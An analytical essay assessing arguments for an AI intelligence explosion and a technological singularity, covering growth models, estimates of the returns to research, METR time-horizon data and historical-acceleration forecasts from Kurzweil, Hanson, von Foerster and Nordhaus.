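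## The argument that AI could improve itself into superintelligence

How much time governments have depends on whether machines that now help with AI research will surpass the researchers and then keep improving themselves. I. J. Good argued in 1965 that they would. The philosopher David Chalmers later broke the argument into separate premises, so a critic has to say which one fails.

Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, used "AI" for a machine at least as intelligent as an average person and "AI+" for one more intelligent than the most intelligent person. "AI++" is at least as far beyond the most intelligent person as that person is beyond a mouse. The argument runs:

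1. People will build AI before long.
2. AI+ will follow soon after AI.
3. AI++ will follow soon after AI+.
4. So AI++ will eventually exist.

Chalmers qualified every line of the argument with "absent defeaters". A defeater is anything that keeps people or machines from using their ability to build more intelligent systems, such as a war, a ban or a lack of interest. *The Singularity* also leaves the timing loose, since "before long" might mean within centuries and "soon after" within decades. Chalmers put the chance of human-level AI before 2100 at over one half, but said in 2010 that he would be surprised to see it within thirty years. A reader could accept every premise and still expect no superintelligence before 2200.

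Massimo Pigliucci, another philosopher, heard Chalmers present the argument in a talk. He complained on the website of IEET, an institute for the ethics of new technology, that Chalmers refused to define AI, AI+ or AI++. Chalmers's written definitions answer part of the complaint. But the definition of AI++ compares how far apart minds are in intelligence, which nobody knows how to measure. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, points out that even people who agreed on how to rank AI systems by intelligence could disagree about what numbers to give them.

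### Objections to the premises

Chalmers argued that human-level AI is achievable if the brain is a machine, because people will eventually be able to emulate the brain, and the emulation will be as intelligent as the original. The mathematician Roger Penrose disagrees. He thinks mathematicians can see the truth of statements that no program could prove, so the brain must use some physics that computers cannot simulate. Few logicians accept that inference, and even if Penrose is right about the physics, engineers might build a machine that uses it. The philosopher John Searle objected that simulating a mind does not produce thought, just as simulating a storm does not get anyone wet. But the argument depends only on what machines can do, so a machine that designed better machines without understanding them would still start the process of self-improvement.

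Emulation gives Chalmers much less help with the step to AI above human level, which requires a method that people can extend. Parents produce human-level intelligence, but nobody knows how to extend that method to produce greater intelligence, and a faithful copy of a brain might have the same drawback. Machine learning looks more promising, since developers have improved it for years by adding computing power, data and better algorithms. The main objection here comes from Acemoglu, who argues that AI will not surpass people at tasks where success is hard to measure. This is a problem for Chalmers's argument because deciding which research to pursue is such a task.

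Large numbers of AI researchers might make up for some of this. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) estimated how many one company could run. Their co-authors include Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic. OpenAI's computers can generate about 10 trillion tokens, or fragments of words, in a day. In one set of tests, AI models used about 500,000 tokens on research tasks lasting up to eight hours. Dividing the daily total by this figure gives 20 million researchers, though Chan and colleagues say the number could be about ten times too high or too low. Frontier companies employ thousands of human researchers. The estimate assumes that expert-level AI will need no more computing power than today's models, and Chan and colleagues concede that a huge number of mediocre researchers might not replace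 one genius.

To get from AI+ to superintelligence, Chalmers assumed that more intelligent systems are proportionately better at designing intelligent systems. He gave the example that the difference in design ability between Alan Turing and an average person is fairly small, yet Turing helped to invent the computer and most people design nothing of importance. This example does not show whether the gains would stay constant or shrink from one generation of machines to the next. If every generation were 10% more intelligent than the one before, the 49th would be over a hundred times as intelligent as the original. If the gains halved each time, from 10% to 5% to 2.5% and so on, intelligence would level off only about 21% above where it began.

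The philosopher David Thorstad presses this point in *Against the singularity hypothesis*. He acknowledges that the hypothesis has eminent defenders and the support of a nontrivial minority of AI researchers, but he thinks its assumptions about growth are implausible. In his view:

- Such an extraordinary claim needs extraordinary evidence.
- Good ideas get harder to find.
- One slow step can hold up all the others.
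- Physics and resources set limits.
- Intelligence rises much more slowly than the computing power behind it.

The claim about computing power is the weakest, because it depends on the scale used to measure progress. Chess ratings are logarithmic, so every 400 extra points multiply the expected odds of winning by ten. Chess programs have gained rating points at a fairly steady rate while computing power has grown exponentially. This progress looks small for the added computing power when measured in rating points, but, as Ord observes, it is exponential when measured in odds. The same problem weakens Chalmers's argument, since "10% more intelligent" has no agreed meaning either. Thorstad's points about harder ideas and slow steps concern rates, and a growth model can make them precise.

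### A model of self-improvement

Let A be the quality of AI software and E the research effort that goes into improving it. Chan and colleagues start from an equation that economists use to study innovation:

dA/dt = A^(1−β) · E^λ

The exponent λ measures how much progress speeds up when research effort increases. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. If it is lower, progress less than doubles in speed because some researchers duplicate one another's work or wait for one another's results. The exponent β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find as the software improves.

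While people do the research, E depends on hiring. Once AI does all of it, better software also supplies more effort. A program that needs half the computing power, for instance, lets a company run twice as many artificial researchers on the same chips. Effort is then proportional to quality, or E = kA, and substituting this into the equation gives

dA/dt = c·A^(1+λ−β),

where c is a constant equal to k^λ. Dividing both sides by A gives a growth rate of c·A^(λ−β). Each time A doubles, the growth rate changes by a factor of 2^(λ−β), so the next doubling takes 2^(β−λ) times as long as the one before.

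Suppose the first doubling takes 12 months.

| | λ − β = 0.3 | λ − β = 0 | λ − β = −0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First doubling | 12 months | 12 months | 12 months |
| Second doubling | 9.7 months | 12 months | 14.8 months |
| Fifth doubling | 5.2 months | 12 months | 27.6 months |
| Tenth doubling | 1.8 months | 12 months | 78 months |
| All ten doublings | 56 months | 120 months | 363 months |

When λ − β is 0.3, each doubling takes about 81% as long as the last. The infinite series of doublings takes 12/(1 − 0.812), or about 64 months, at which point A is infinite in the model. When λ − β is −0.3, each doubling takes 23% longer than the last. The software still improves without limit, but the tenth doubling takes six and a half years, and all ten take about thirty.

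In both cases, AI improves itself with no human help. Recursive self-improvement is therefore not enough for an intelligence explosion, because the gain from extra effort must also outpace the growing difficulty of the work. Observers might struggle to tell the cases apart at first, because after two doublings the accelerating path has taken about 22 months and the slowing one about 27, and an error in measuring A could easily hide that gap.

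### Why growth would stop short of infinity

On the accelerating path, the twentieth doubling takes about a week and the fortieth less than three hours. No laboratory could design, train and test a new model in three hours, so the equation must stop holding before the fortieth doubling.

Ord traces the problem to the "generation time", his term for how long each round of AI producing better AI takes. The equation treats improvement as continuous, but real improvement comes in steps. If every step takes at least some minimum time, only a finite number can happen before any given date. Each adds a finite amount, so the total stays finite however large the steps become. For improvement to reach infinity by some date, generation times would have to shrink towards zero fast enough for their sum to be finite. Halving each time would be fast enough, but shrinking as 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on would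 be too slow, because those numbers add up to infinity.

A minimum generation time stops the worked example from reaching infinity in finite time. Suppose every doubling needs a three-month training run. The first seven doublings still take 49 months. The eighth would have taken 2.8 months but now takes three, as does every later one. By month 64, when the original equation gives infinity, the software has doubled 12 times and is 4,096 times as good as at the start. From then on it grows exponentially, by a factor of 16 each year.

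Ord thinks a real explosion might go through similar phases. Progress would begin at a rate that human researchers set, then speed up as AI shortened the loop. Once the loop could get no shorter, progress would settle into much faster exponential growth, and finally level off near some ceiling. Chips, training data or the design of neural networks might impose that ceiling long before any limit on intelligence itself did. Some loops are already short, since an AI agent can rewrite the software tools around it in seconds. But those tools are a small part of what makes a good AI researcher, and developing a successor to today's most advanced chip-making machines might take decades.

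Thorstad is right that physical limits make infinite growth impossible, but this does little to refute the intelligence explosion. It only means that an explosion would have to stop somewhere. To rule one out, he would need to show that the limits are close to AI's current level.

### Estimates of the returns to research

Researchers usually report λ and β as a ratio, r = λ/β, which they call the returns to research effort. Progress accelerates if r is above 1 and slows if it is below 1.

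Thorstad's point about ideas has strong support. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb studied research on computer chips, crops, medicines and other products. They divided the growth rate of each output by the number of researchers working on it and found that research productivity was falling sharply. Doubling the density of chips every two years, for example, came to require more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s.

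The same figures imply a high r for chips. In the model, when output grows at a steady rate, r equals the growth rate of output divided by the growth rate of effort. Chip density grew by about 35% a year and research effort by about 7%, which puts r at about 5. For the American economy as a whole, the study's estimates imply an r of only about a third. So a field's returns can be high enough to support an explosion even as ideas get much harder to find. But Bloom and colleagues counted spending on equipment as well as people, so their ratios are too high for a case in which AI supplies more labour and the number of chips stays fixed.

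The evidence for AI software is thinner. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) drew on a 2024 study of software research by Ege Erdil and colleagues, and concluded that returns might be high enough for hyperbolic growth but that the evidence was inconclusive. Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill made newer estimates for three subfields of AI research, measuring effort by the number of people who had published papers in each. Chan and colleagues report that the central values of r in these estimates are between 1.2 and 1.9. The 90% intervals are 0.73 to 2.09, 0.38 to 2.71 and 1.07 to 3.21. Two of them extend below 1, so the data do not rule out slowing progress in those subfields.

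Chan and colleagues averaged the central estimates to get λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, a difference of 0.39, which means each doubling takes about 76% as long as the last. They began with a doubling time of 4.5 months, a recent estimate of how quickly software improvements double the efficiency of AI training. In their calculation, progress becomes ten times faster after about 17 months, so a year of progress at today's rate would take about five weeks. The calculated speed becomes infinite less than two months later, at which point the calculation breaks down.

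The value of 1.40 for λ looks suspicious. Ord notes that economists normally assume λ is at most 1, because researchers get in one another's way. At 1.40, doubling the number of researchers would make progress 2.6 times as fast. One likely explanation is that computing power grew alongside the research workforce, so gains from extra chips were attributed to researchers. Chan and colleagues themselves warn of this bias. If λ were 1 and β stayed at 1.01, progress would not accelerate. If λ were 1 and the ratio r stayed at 1.39, β would be 0.72 and the tenfold speed-up would take about 23 months instead of 17.

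The estimates could also be too low. Most leave out improvements that developers make after the main training run, such as teaching a model to use tools, and counting these would raise r. The estimates are compatible with an explosion and perhaps somewhat support it, but they fall far short of the extraordinary evidence that Thorstad demands. AI researchers as a group also seem doubtful. In a survey that Google DeepMind cites, they gave a median probability of 20% to explosive growth two years after machines reach human level.

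### Computing power, experiments and data

The model above also leaves out everything research needs besides researchers. A million artificial scientists sharing one laboratory would spend most of their time waiting to use it. In AI research, they would have to share a limited supply of chips to run their experiments.

How much this matters depends on how large an experiment has to be. Suppose a reliable test of a new idea needs 1% of the computing power of the largest training run. If the largest run becomes ten times bigger, each test needs ten times as much computing power, and a fixed stock of chips can run only a tenth as many. Chan and colleagues report that, on the limited data available, software alone could not produce an intelligence explosion in that case. More efficient algorithms would not help, because they reduce the computing power needed for experiments and full training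 runs in the same proportion. But if researchers can learn what works from tests that stay small, the bottleneck mostly disappears. Developers already extrapolate from very small models to large ones. Still, small tests would have undervalued the transformer, the design behind today's language models, because it brings large gains at high computing power and fairly small ones at low.

Data could also run short, because the supply of internet text is on course to grow too slowly after 2028 to support even today's rate of progress. In mathematics and programming, models can instead learn from their own successful attempts at problems. AI research has some of this advantage, since an agent can change a training program and measure whether the next model learns faster. Biology often lacks it because its experiments are slow and noisy.

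Another limit is the work that AI cannot speed up. The formula for drug development also applies to AI research. If a tenth of the work stayed at human speed, the whole could never go more than ten times faster. Tom Davidson, who studies intelligence explosions at Forethought, and colleagues have shown that growth could in principle still explode if AI took over the remaining tasks quickly enough. Nobody has good data on which tasks AI would be unable to speed up. Training runs are the most obvious delay, since they can take three months or more, though developers can improve an existing model in the meantime.

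Bottlenecks are Thorstad's strongest objection, because a single one could stop an intelligence explosion even if returns to research are high. But they matter much less if they take effect late. If they slowed progress only after AI research had sped up tenfold, AI could already have changed radically.

### METR's time horizons

The best-known evidence on how close AI is to doing research comes from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. METR times skilled people on a large set of mostly software tasks and has AI models attempt the same tasks. It then estimates each model's "time horizon", which is the length of task, measured by how long it takes people, that the model completes half the time.

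The length of tasks that leading models could complete in METR's original set doubled about every four months, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) added much longer and more open-ended tasks in November and found that some capabilities were still growing exponentially. Chan and colleagues estimated that the recent doubling time was closer to three months, and tentatively expected that AI would complete research projects lasting several months by mid-2028.

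The trend in METR's time horizons is more reliable than the individual estimates. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, redid the analysis to allow for uncertainty about how long people need for each task. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a systematic error in the human times could make the horizons 2.3 times too long or too short. Very long tasks are also scarce. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, reports that METR put the horizon of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, up from about five for Opus 4.5, with a 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours for Opus 4.6. In January Cotra forecast a horizon of about 24 hours by the end of the year, but by early March that already seemed to her much too cautious.

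Equal steps on METR's scale are not always equally hard for AI. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) reanalysed data on 228 tasks and 26 AI models and found that tasks that take a person 30 minutes are barely harder for AI than tasks that take two minutes. Going from three minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. This makes some of the early growth less impressive, but it does not explain away the later rise from five hours to 12, which is above the two-to-30-minute range.

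A bigger question is whether success on METR's tasks carries over to ordinary research. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared estimates based on METR's scale with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. At an 80% success rate, the estimated horizons were 33 times as long as those inside OpenAI and 41 times as long as those inside Google. A constant gap of 33 times is about five doublings, so at four months per doubling it would delay any given milestone by only about 20 months. But Naam also found the gap widening, with OpenAI's internal horizon growing much more slowly between June and October than the forecasts implied. If that continues, the delay will keep getting longer.

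METR's tests of judgement also give reason for caution. Newsroom America reports that METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI, and its staff found none of them useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found a similar pattern in other benchmarks. Progress had sped up on three measures, all concentrated in programming and mathematics, where computers can check the answers.

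An infinite time horizon would not amount to superintelligence. Ord explains that it would mean perfect reliability on the kinds of task in the test, however long they were. Such a model could still lack creativity or the ability to keep learning. Time horizons are good evidence that AI can take over more of the engineering in AI research, but much weaker evidence for Chalmers's AI+.

### How far AI already speeds up its own development

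Anthropic and OpenAI have begun to release figures that give more direct evidence about the feedback loop. Chan and colleagues cite Anthropic's report that AI did 26% of the company's research and development work with only high-level human supervision in August 2026, up from 1% in March. But a company could automate much of its routine work without progressing much faster, so the important measurement is the pace of progress itself.

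METR tried to measure how much faster Anthropic was improving its models. Its staff spent eleven weeks with the company between August and October, interviewing about fifteen employees and studying internal data. They tracked Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks into one score. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the score had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it had before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration at the time of the study.

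That is the most direct evidence so far that the loop has begun to work, but the estimate varies with the method. Other reasonable analyses gave speed-ups from 1.1 to 2.9 times, and including models from all developers gave 1.4. The 80% is a judgement that METR calls substantially uncertain. Outsiders cannot check much of the reasoning. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to keep it from competitors.

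OpenAI's data also support a real acceleration in 2026. The company published the log-perplexity of 13 models on a fixed sample from its own code. Log-perplexity measures how badly a model predicts the next piece of text, so lower is better. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, found that log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast. Larger training runs, better data or better algorithms could each lower it, with or without help from AI, so the figures don't establish what caused the acceleration.

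In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) thinks METR's findings at Anthropic clearly bring forward the date at which AI will do all AI research, but only moderately raise the chance of an intelligence explosion afterwards. He describes a loop with three links: better models supply more research labour, more labour adds to the total research effort, and more effort produces better models. He now thinks the first link is much stronger than he had believed. A shortage of chips would weaken the second. He argues that a doubling of the pace without faster growth in computing power refutes economists who expected the shortage to be felt at once, but that it might still be felt later. He concludes that an explosion might or might not follow.

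### The AI Futures Project's forecasts

The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the 2025 scenario *AI 2027*, drew a bolder conclusion from the same findings. Its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) estimated that progress was 1.7 times as fast as it would be without AI. Crediting AI with 80% of METR's extra 90% gives about the same result, but applying that share to the figure for all developers gives only about 1.3.

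They forecast the arrival of a "superhuman AI researcher", an AI so good that a company would rather rely on it alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. Their methods gave these dates:

| Method | Superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| Extending the recent growth in AI's skill at choosing research | July or September 2027 |
| Extending employees' reports of how much AI helps them | Mid-2028 |
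| Extending the share of Anthropic's research that AI does | Late 2027 |
| Extending the speed-up that each gain in capability brings | July or December 2027 |
| Running their full model, restricted to cases that match the 1.7-fold speed-up | February 2027 |

All the forecasters now think such a system will probably arrive in 2027. They give a 35–65% chance that AI better than top experts at virtually all tasks will follow before 2028. These forecasts assume no substantial deliberate slowdown. Chalmers counts such a slowdown as a defeater, and Lifland and colleagues argue for one.

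The agreement between the methods is less impressive than it looks because most of them extend recent trends at the same few companies. If 2026 was an unusually good year, those methods will all be wrong together. The full model had also just failed a test. In August, even under its most aggressive version, the chance of a 1.7-times speed-up by November was less than 4%. Lifland and colleagues admit that they do not yet know why the model was wrong. They published quickly because they considered the matter urgent.

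Their earlier record is mixed. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that progress on measurable quantities had run at about 65% of the pace in the original scenario, a figure they later raised to about 75%. The scenario overestimated the pace of progress, while the August model underestimated it. They deserve credit for making forecasts precise enough to be proved wrong, but a range of several years around their dates seems more sensible than a range of months.

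Companies already have some of the missing evidence. Chan and colleagues want governments to consider making developers report how they divide spending between human researchers, computing power for experiments and computing power for running AI researchers, because better estimates of r depend on those figures. Ord suggests that developers also report their generation times, but he warns that no finite record can prove that growth is heading for a singularity. For example, if an AI's capability grew by 10% one month, 20% the next and 30% the next, and continued in that pattern, it would grow faster than any exponential but never reach infinity.

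Society could face serious trouble even without an intelligence explosion. Davidson expects automating AI research to make progress two to three times as fast, even if progress then stopped accelerating. A decade of progress at the old rate would then take about three to five years, and he does not think people could handle that.

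## The argument from accelerating historical trends

An older argument for a singularity uses records that cover thousands or even millions of years, whereas forecasts based on the speed of AI research rely on a few years of data from a few companies. Its supporters hold that change has been speeding up for as far back as anyone can trace, and that if the pattern continues, a break will come this century, even if nobody yet knows what will cause it.

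### Kurzweil's law of accelerating returns

In his 2001 essay, Kurzweil argues that technological progress speeds itself up in two ways. Each stage supplies the tools for the next. People also spend more on improving a technology as it becomes more cost-effective, which raises the rate of exponential growth itself. He says a method, or "paradigm", such as shrinking the transistors on a chip, produces exponential growth until engineers have exhausted it, and then a different method takes over.

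Computing is Kurzweil's best example. He plotted how much computing speed $1,000 would buy on 49 machines from across the twentieth century. The machines used five paradigms in turn: mechanical calculators, relays, vacuum tubes, transistors and integrated circuits. Speed per dollar doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years until 1966, and about every year by 2001. The economist William Nordhaus (2017) found in *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity* that the cost of a standard computation fell by 53% a year from 1940 to 2014.

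Kurzweil expected transistors to stop shrinking by 2019, and in 2005 he thought three-dimensional molecular circuits, perhaps made of carbon nanotubes, would come next. Computing has kept getting cheaper, as he predicted, but molecular circuits have not replaced silicon chips, which AI companies still use to train their models.

A bigger difficulty is that progress in computers doesn't show that other technologies are accelerating. Nordhaus points out that much as people may love their iPhones, what the phones produce can't replace food. Kurzweil needs evidence that all technology is accelerating, and he uses milestones to provide it.

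### Milestones chosen in hindsight

In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), Kurzweil charts turning points from the origin of life to the World Wide Web. He plots the number of years from each event to the next against the number of years since the event, both on logarithmic scales, where each step multiplies the figure by ten. The points lie close to a straight line. The gaps shrink from two billion years, between the first life and complex cells, to 14 years, between the personal computer and the web.

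Kurzweil foresaw the objection that he had picked events to fit the trend, so he combined fifteen lists, including ones from the *Encyclopaedia Britannica*, the American Museum of Natural History and the astronomer Carl Sagan. Theodore Modis, the forecaster who favours S-curves, grouped the overlapping entries into 28 "canonical milestones". The events still fell along a line when plotted.

Using fifteen lists doesn't remove a bias that all of them share. People know and care more about recent events, and the chart's design turns that bias into a straight line. Suppose someone lists events from 10,000, 1,000, 100 and 10 years ago, only because they know less about remote times. The gaps between the events are 9,000, 900 and 90 years, which form a perfectly straight line on Kurzweil's axes.

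Some of the acceleration is surely real. Life consisted of single cells for far longer than humans have existed, and no choice of events would change that. But forecasting requires knowing how quickly change is accelerating, and the charts fit badly with Kurzweil's claim that the rate of innovation doubles every decade. If that had always been true, innovation a thousand years ago would have been 2^100, or about 10^30, times slower, which is too slow for anyone to have invented anything.

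*The 21st Century Singularity and its Big History Implications*, an article in the *Journal of Big History*, points out that the line actually matches a hyperbola, on which the gaps between milestones shrink to nothing at about the present day. In 2005 a blogger at the Washington Monthly extended the line and complained that the singularity should be "right on our doorstep, not 40 years away". Kurzweil replied that one can validly extend a chart with an ordinary time axis, but not one with two logarithmic scales. He was right, because "years ago" reaches zero today by definition. But this also means that the milestone charts cannot support 2045 or any other date.

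Kurzweil wrote in January 2001 that the next 25 years would bring a century of progress at the 2001 rate, and that the twentieth century had brought only about 25 years' worth. That period has now passed, so if he was right, there should have been about four times as much technological change between 2001 and 2026 as between 1900 and 2000. This is arguable for computing but very hard to believe for transport, housing, energy and medicine, since the twentieth century brought aircraft, antibiotics and electricity in most homes.

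### Whether one S-curve follows another

Modis drew the opposite conclusion from much the same milestones. He thinks the rate of change is following an S-curve and is about to decline. According to Modis (2012), an exponential trend required more milestones in 2025 than in the entire twentieth century. In a later update, *Forecasting the Growth of Complexity and Change*, he adds that an exponential trend predicted milestones in 2008, 2015 and 2018, and that none appeared. Based on his own curve, he expects the next one around 2033, possibly a cluster of achievements in AI, robotics, nanotechnology and bioengineering.

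Those missed dates are evidence against a smooth exponential, but Modis himself decides what counts as a milestone. Someone else might count the smartphone, gene editing or the rise of deep learning, which would raise the argument about hindsight again.

An S-curve looks exponential at first but then levels off, so Kurzweil's forecast requires new curves to keep replacing the old ones. Whether the total keeps growing exponentially depends on the size and timing of the new curves. If one arrives every ten years and each raises the ceiling tenfold, the total grows exponentially, though unevenly. If each adds only as much as the last, the total grows in a straight line. If the new curves take longer and longer to arrive, growth slows.

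Computing power has kept growing exponentially through five paradigms, but passenger aircraft speeds have stalled. Jets replaced propellers on long routes around 1960, the supersonic Concorde was later retired, and today's airliners cruise at about the same speed as the early jets. Modis (2011), in *There Will Be No Singularity*, accepts that S-curves follow one another but says that periods of slow growth separate them. Kurzweil has shown that exponential growth can outlast a single technology, but not that a successor will always arrive in time to sustain it.

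### Hanson's growth modes

The economist Robin Hanson also describes history as a series of takeovers, but he measures it by world output instead of inventions. In *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (1998), he assembled 54 estimates of output going back to two million BC. For most of that time, population stands in for output, because nearly everyone lived close to subsistence. He found that three periods of exponential growth, which he calls modes, fit the record well.

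| Mode | Doubling time of output | When it became the largest part |
|---|---|---|
| Foraging | 224,000 years | 2 million BC |
| Farming | 909 years | About 4900 BC |
| Industry | 6.3 years | 2020 |

The industrial figure describes the growth of the industrial mode alone. World output was doubling more slowly when Hanson wrote, about every 15 years, and he attributed this to a long transition during which the older mode still held back total growth. Farming grew about 250 times as fast as foraging, and industry about 140 times as fast as farming. If another mode brought a similar jump, output would double every one to two and a half weeks. Hanson thought this might happen within a century.

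This forecast is much less certain than its range of weeks suggests. It depends on two jumps in economic growth, plus a third that Hanson gets by treating the growth of animal brains as an earlier mode. He also fitted a simpler model with four modes, which matched the data almost as well but allowed a next doubling time of anything from 18 days to four years.

Growth has not accelerated as Hanson's preferred model predicted. His formula for the industrial mode implies that output should have been doubling every 12 or 13 years by 2020. David Roodman (2020) reports in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate* that output took about 19 years to double between 2000 and 2019.

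This weakens his numbers more than his broader idea. If growth stays steady within a mode and then jumps, a long period of ordinary growth is no evidence against another jump, so the theory is hard to refute soon. In *Testing My Growth Model*, Hanson allows about a century for the economy to shift, within a span of five years, to doubling at least every month.

### The 2026 "doomsday"

Other researchers think the record shows one continuous acceleration, and the date of their most famous forecast has just passed. In November 1960, Heinz von Foerster, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot, of the University of Illinois's electrical engineering department, published "Doomsday: Friday, 13 November, A.D. 2026" in *Science*. They wrote that human population would approach infinity on that date if it kept growing as it had for the previous two thousand years.

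Biologists usually assume that crowding slows a population down, as it does for fruit flies in a milk bottle. Von Foerster and colleagues argued that people are different because they communicate. More people can form larger and more effective coalitions against nature, so a bigger population should grow faster. If N is the population and t the time in years, their rule was

dN/dt = a₀N^(1 + 1/k),

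where a₀ and k are constants. They fitted it to 24 estimates of world population between the time of Christ and 1958, and found that k was 0.99. Growth was therefore almost exactly proportional to the square of the population, which is the hyperbolic case that reaches infinity at a finite date. The solution was

N = 179 billion / (2026.87 − t)^0.99.

The decimal .87 of a year falls on 13 November, von Foerster's birthday. Sciencing's *How A 1960's Physicist Predicted The World Is Going To End* reports that he supposedly chose the day as a joke. The fit was uncertain by five and a half years either way, so the data could not have determined the day or even the year.

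The table compares the formula with United Nations estimates of the actual population.

| Middle of year | Formula (billions) | Actual (billions) | Yearly growth in the formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 | 3.0 | 1.5% |
| 1975 | 3.6 | 4.1 | 1.9% |
| 1990 | 5.1 | 5.3 | 2.7% |
| 2000 | 7.0 | 6.2 | 3.8% |
| 2010 | 11.2 | 7.0 | 6.0% |
| 2020 | 28.6 | 7.9 | 16% |
| 2025 | 131 | 8.2 | 72% |

On 13 November 2026, when the formula reached infinity, there were about 8.3 billion people.

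For more than thirty years, the world's population stayed ahead of the forecast. Umpleby's list of follow-ups includes a 1987 item from *Science* titled "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule", and Willms, in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming*, notes that population was still ahead in 1994, halfway to the forecast date. By then, the actual growth rate had long been falling. It peaked at a little over 2% a year in the 1960s, while the rate in the formula kept rising and overtook it in the mid-1970s. Because the population was about 12% larger than the formula required at that point, the lead took nearly twenty years to disappear, and anyone watching only the total would have noticed the change a generation late.

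Population growth slowed because people had fewer children, while food supplies per person were rising. This history does not support *End of the world in 2026*, a blog post that tests the formula against later data and attributes the formula's failure to its lack of a resource limit. Women had about five children each on average in 1960 and have a little over two today. Von Foerster and colleagues had suggested lowering birth rates through a control system they called a "peoplo-stat", perhaps by taxing families with more than two children. Some governments did use pressure or force, most notoriously China's, but in most countries families became smaller as people moved to cities, girls stayed in school and contraception became available.

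The formula failed because it left out income per person. For most of history, better technology fed more people, who produced more technology. Once families used their extra wealth to live better and had fewer children, this loop no longer worked as the formula required. In *1960*, Alexander (2019) uses this change as his main explanation for how the singularity was "cancelled". He adds that AI might restart the process, because money could be turned into researchers without the years it takes to raise children.

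Von Foerster was using the equation to draw attention to population control. Time's *Doomsday in 2026 A.D* reported in 1960 that he did not believe the population would become infinite. His paper nevertheless presented the equation's good fit to the past as a reason to trust it for the near future. The fit was weaker than it appeared. For the year 1, the equation gives about 95 million people, whereas most modern estimates are at least 170 million. *End of the world in 2026* also finds that moving doomsday to about 2100, with a different value of k, fits the data reasonably well.

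### From population to world output

Modelling world output instead of population avoids the problem that stopped von Foerster's curve, since output can grow even when families are small. Roodman, then at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, fitted such a model to output since 10,000 BC. It allows for random shocks, so a plague or a change in climate can delay growth by centuries. In his preferred estimate, each doubling of output multiplies its growth rate by about 1.46. The median date at which output becomes infinite in the model is 2047, and the chance that it never does is about 1 in 10^69.

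Roodman does not take that result literally, because infinite output would break the laws of physics. He thinks it shows that the world economy may be less stable than two centuries of steady growth suggest, and that it could either grow explosively, most plausibly through AI, or collapse. His best argument is that economic models naturally produce accelerating growth if people can reinvest output in everything that production requires, including technology, and that they produce steady growth only when economists build it in.

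But American output per person has grown steadily since 1820, by about 1.7% a year on average. According to *Hyperbolic growth*, the time world output took to double fell from 1,000 years to 15 by 1975, then rose to 20 or more. Leaving out the shocks, a curve that reaches infinity in 2047 should by now be growing at nearly 9% a year, but the world economy is growing at about 3%.

Open Philanthropy replies in its summary of Roodman's work that earlier slowdowns ended in bursts of innovation such as the European Enlightenment, and that this could happen again. A participant in the online discussion *Are we approaching the singularity* argues that a slow period makes further slow growth more likely, and that Roodman's model doesn't account for this. The participant estimates that the present stagnation should push Roodman's date back by at least 20 to 40 years.

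Some economists doubt that technology has been growing exponentially, let alone faster. In *Is Growth Additive*, Jones, López-Salido and Philippon (2026) studied total factor productivity, which measures how much an economy produces from a given amount of labour and capital. They found that across countries and periods it rises by roughly equal amounts rather than equal percentages. A one-point annual gain is 1% growth when the level is 100 but 0.5% when it is 200. If that pattern holds, the growth rate falls as productivity steadily rises, and acceleration would require something new.

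### Nordhaus's tests for an economic singularity

Nordhaus worked out what an approaching singularity should look like in economic data. He defined a singularity as economic growth above 20% a year. In his model, whether one occurs depends on how easily computers and software can replace labour and other ordinary inputs.

Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution. If it is 1.25 and computing becomes 10% cheaper relative to labour, businesses use about 12.5% more computing relative to labour. The share of spending that goes to computing rises as computing gets cheaper, until the economy consists mostly of information producing more information. If the elasticity is below 1, that share shrinks, and even rapid progress in computing eventually makes little difference. Nordhaus simulated an economy with an elasticity of 1.25 and technology that made capital 10% more effective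 each year. Growth went "off the charts" after about 70 years.

He then applied six tests to American data, most of which ended between 2012 and 2015.

| Sign of an approaching singularity | Result | Date if the trend continued |
|---|---|---|
| Capital replaces labour easily (elasticity above 1) | Ambiguous | None |
| Productivity growth is rising | Not met | None |
| Capital's share of income is rising | Met | About 2100 |
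| Capital is growing ever faster relative to output | Not met | None |
| Information capital is a rising share of all capital | Met | Over 100 years away |
| Productivity is accelerating outside information technology | Not met | None |

Two of the six tests were met, both weakly, and Nordhaus concluded that the singularity was not near. With the sixth test, he responded to people in Silicon Valley who said that official statistics missed the gains from digital technology. If they were right, the industries that use the technology should have shown unexplained gains, and broadly they did not. In a revised version, Nordhaus (2021) used a somewhat different list of tests, including wage growth, and again found only two trends pointing towards a singularity, both more than a century from reaching it.

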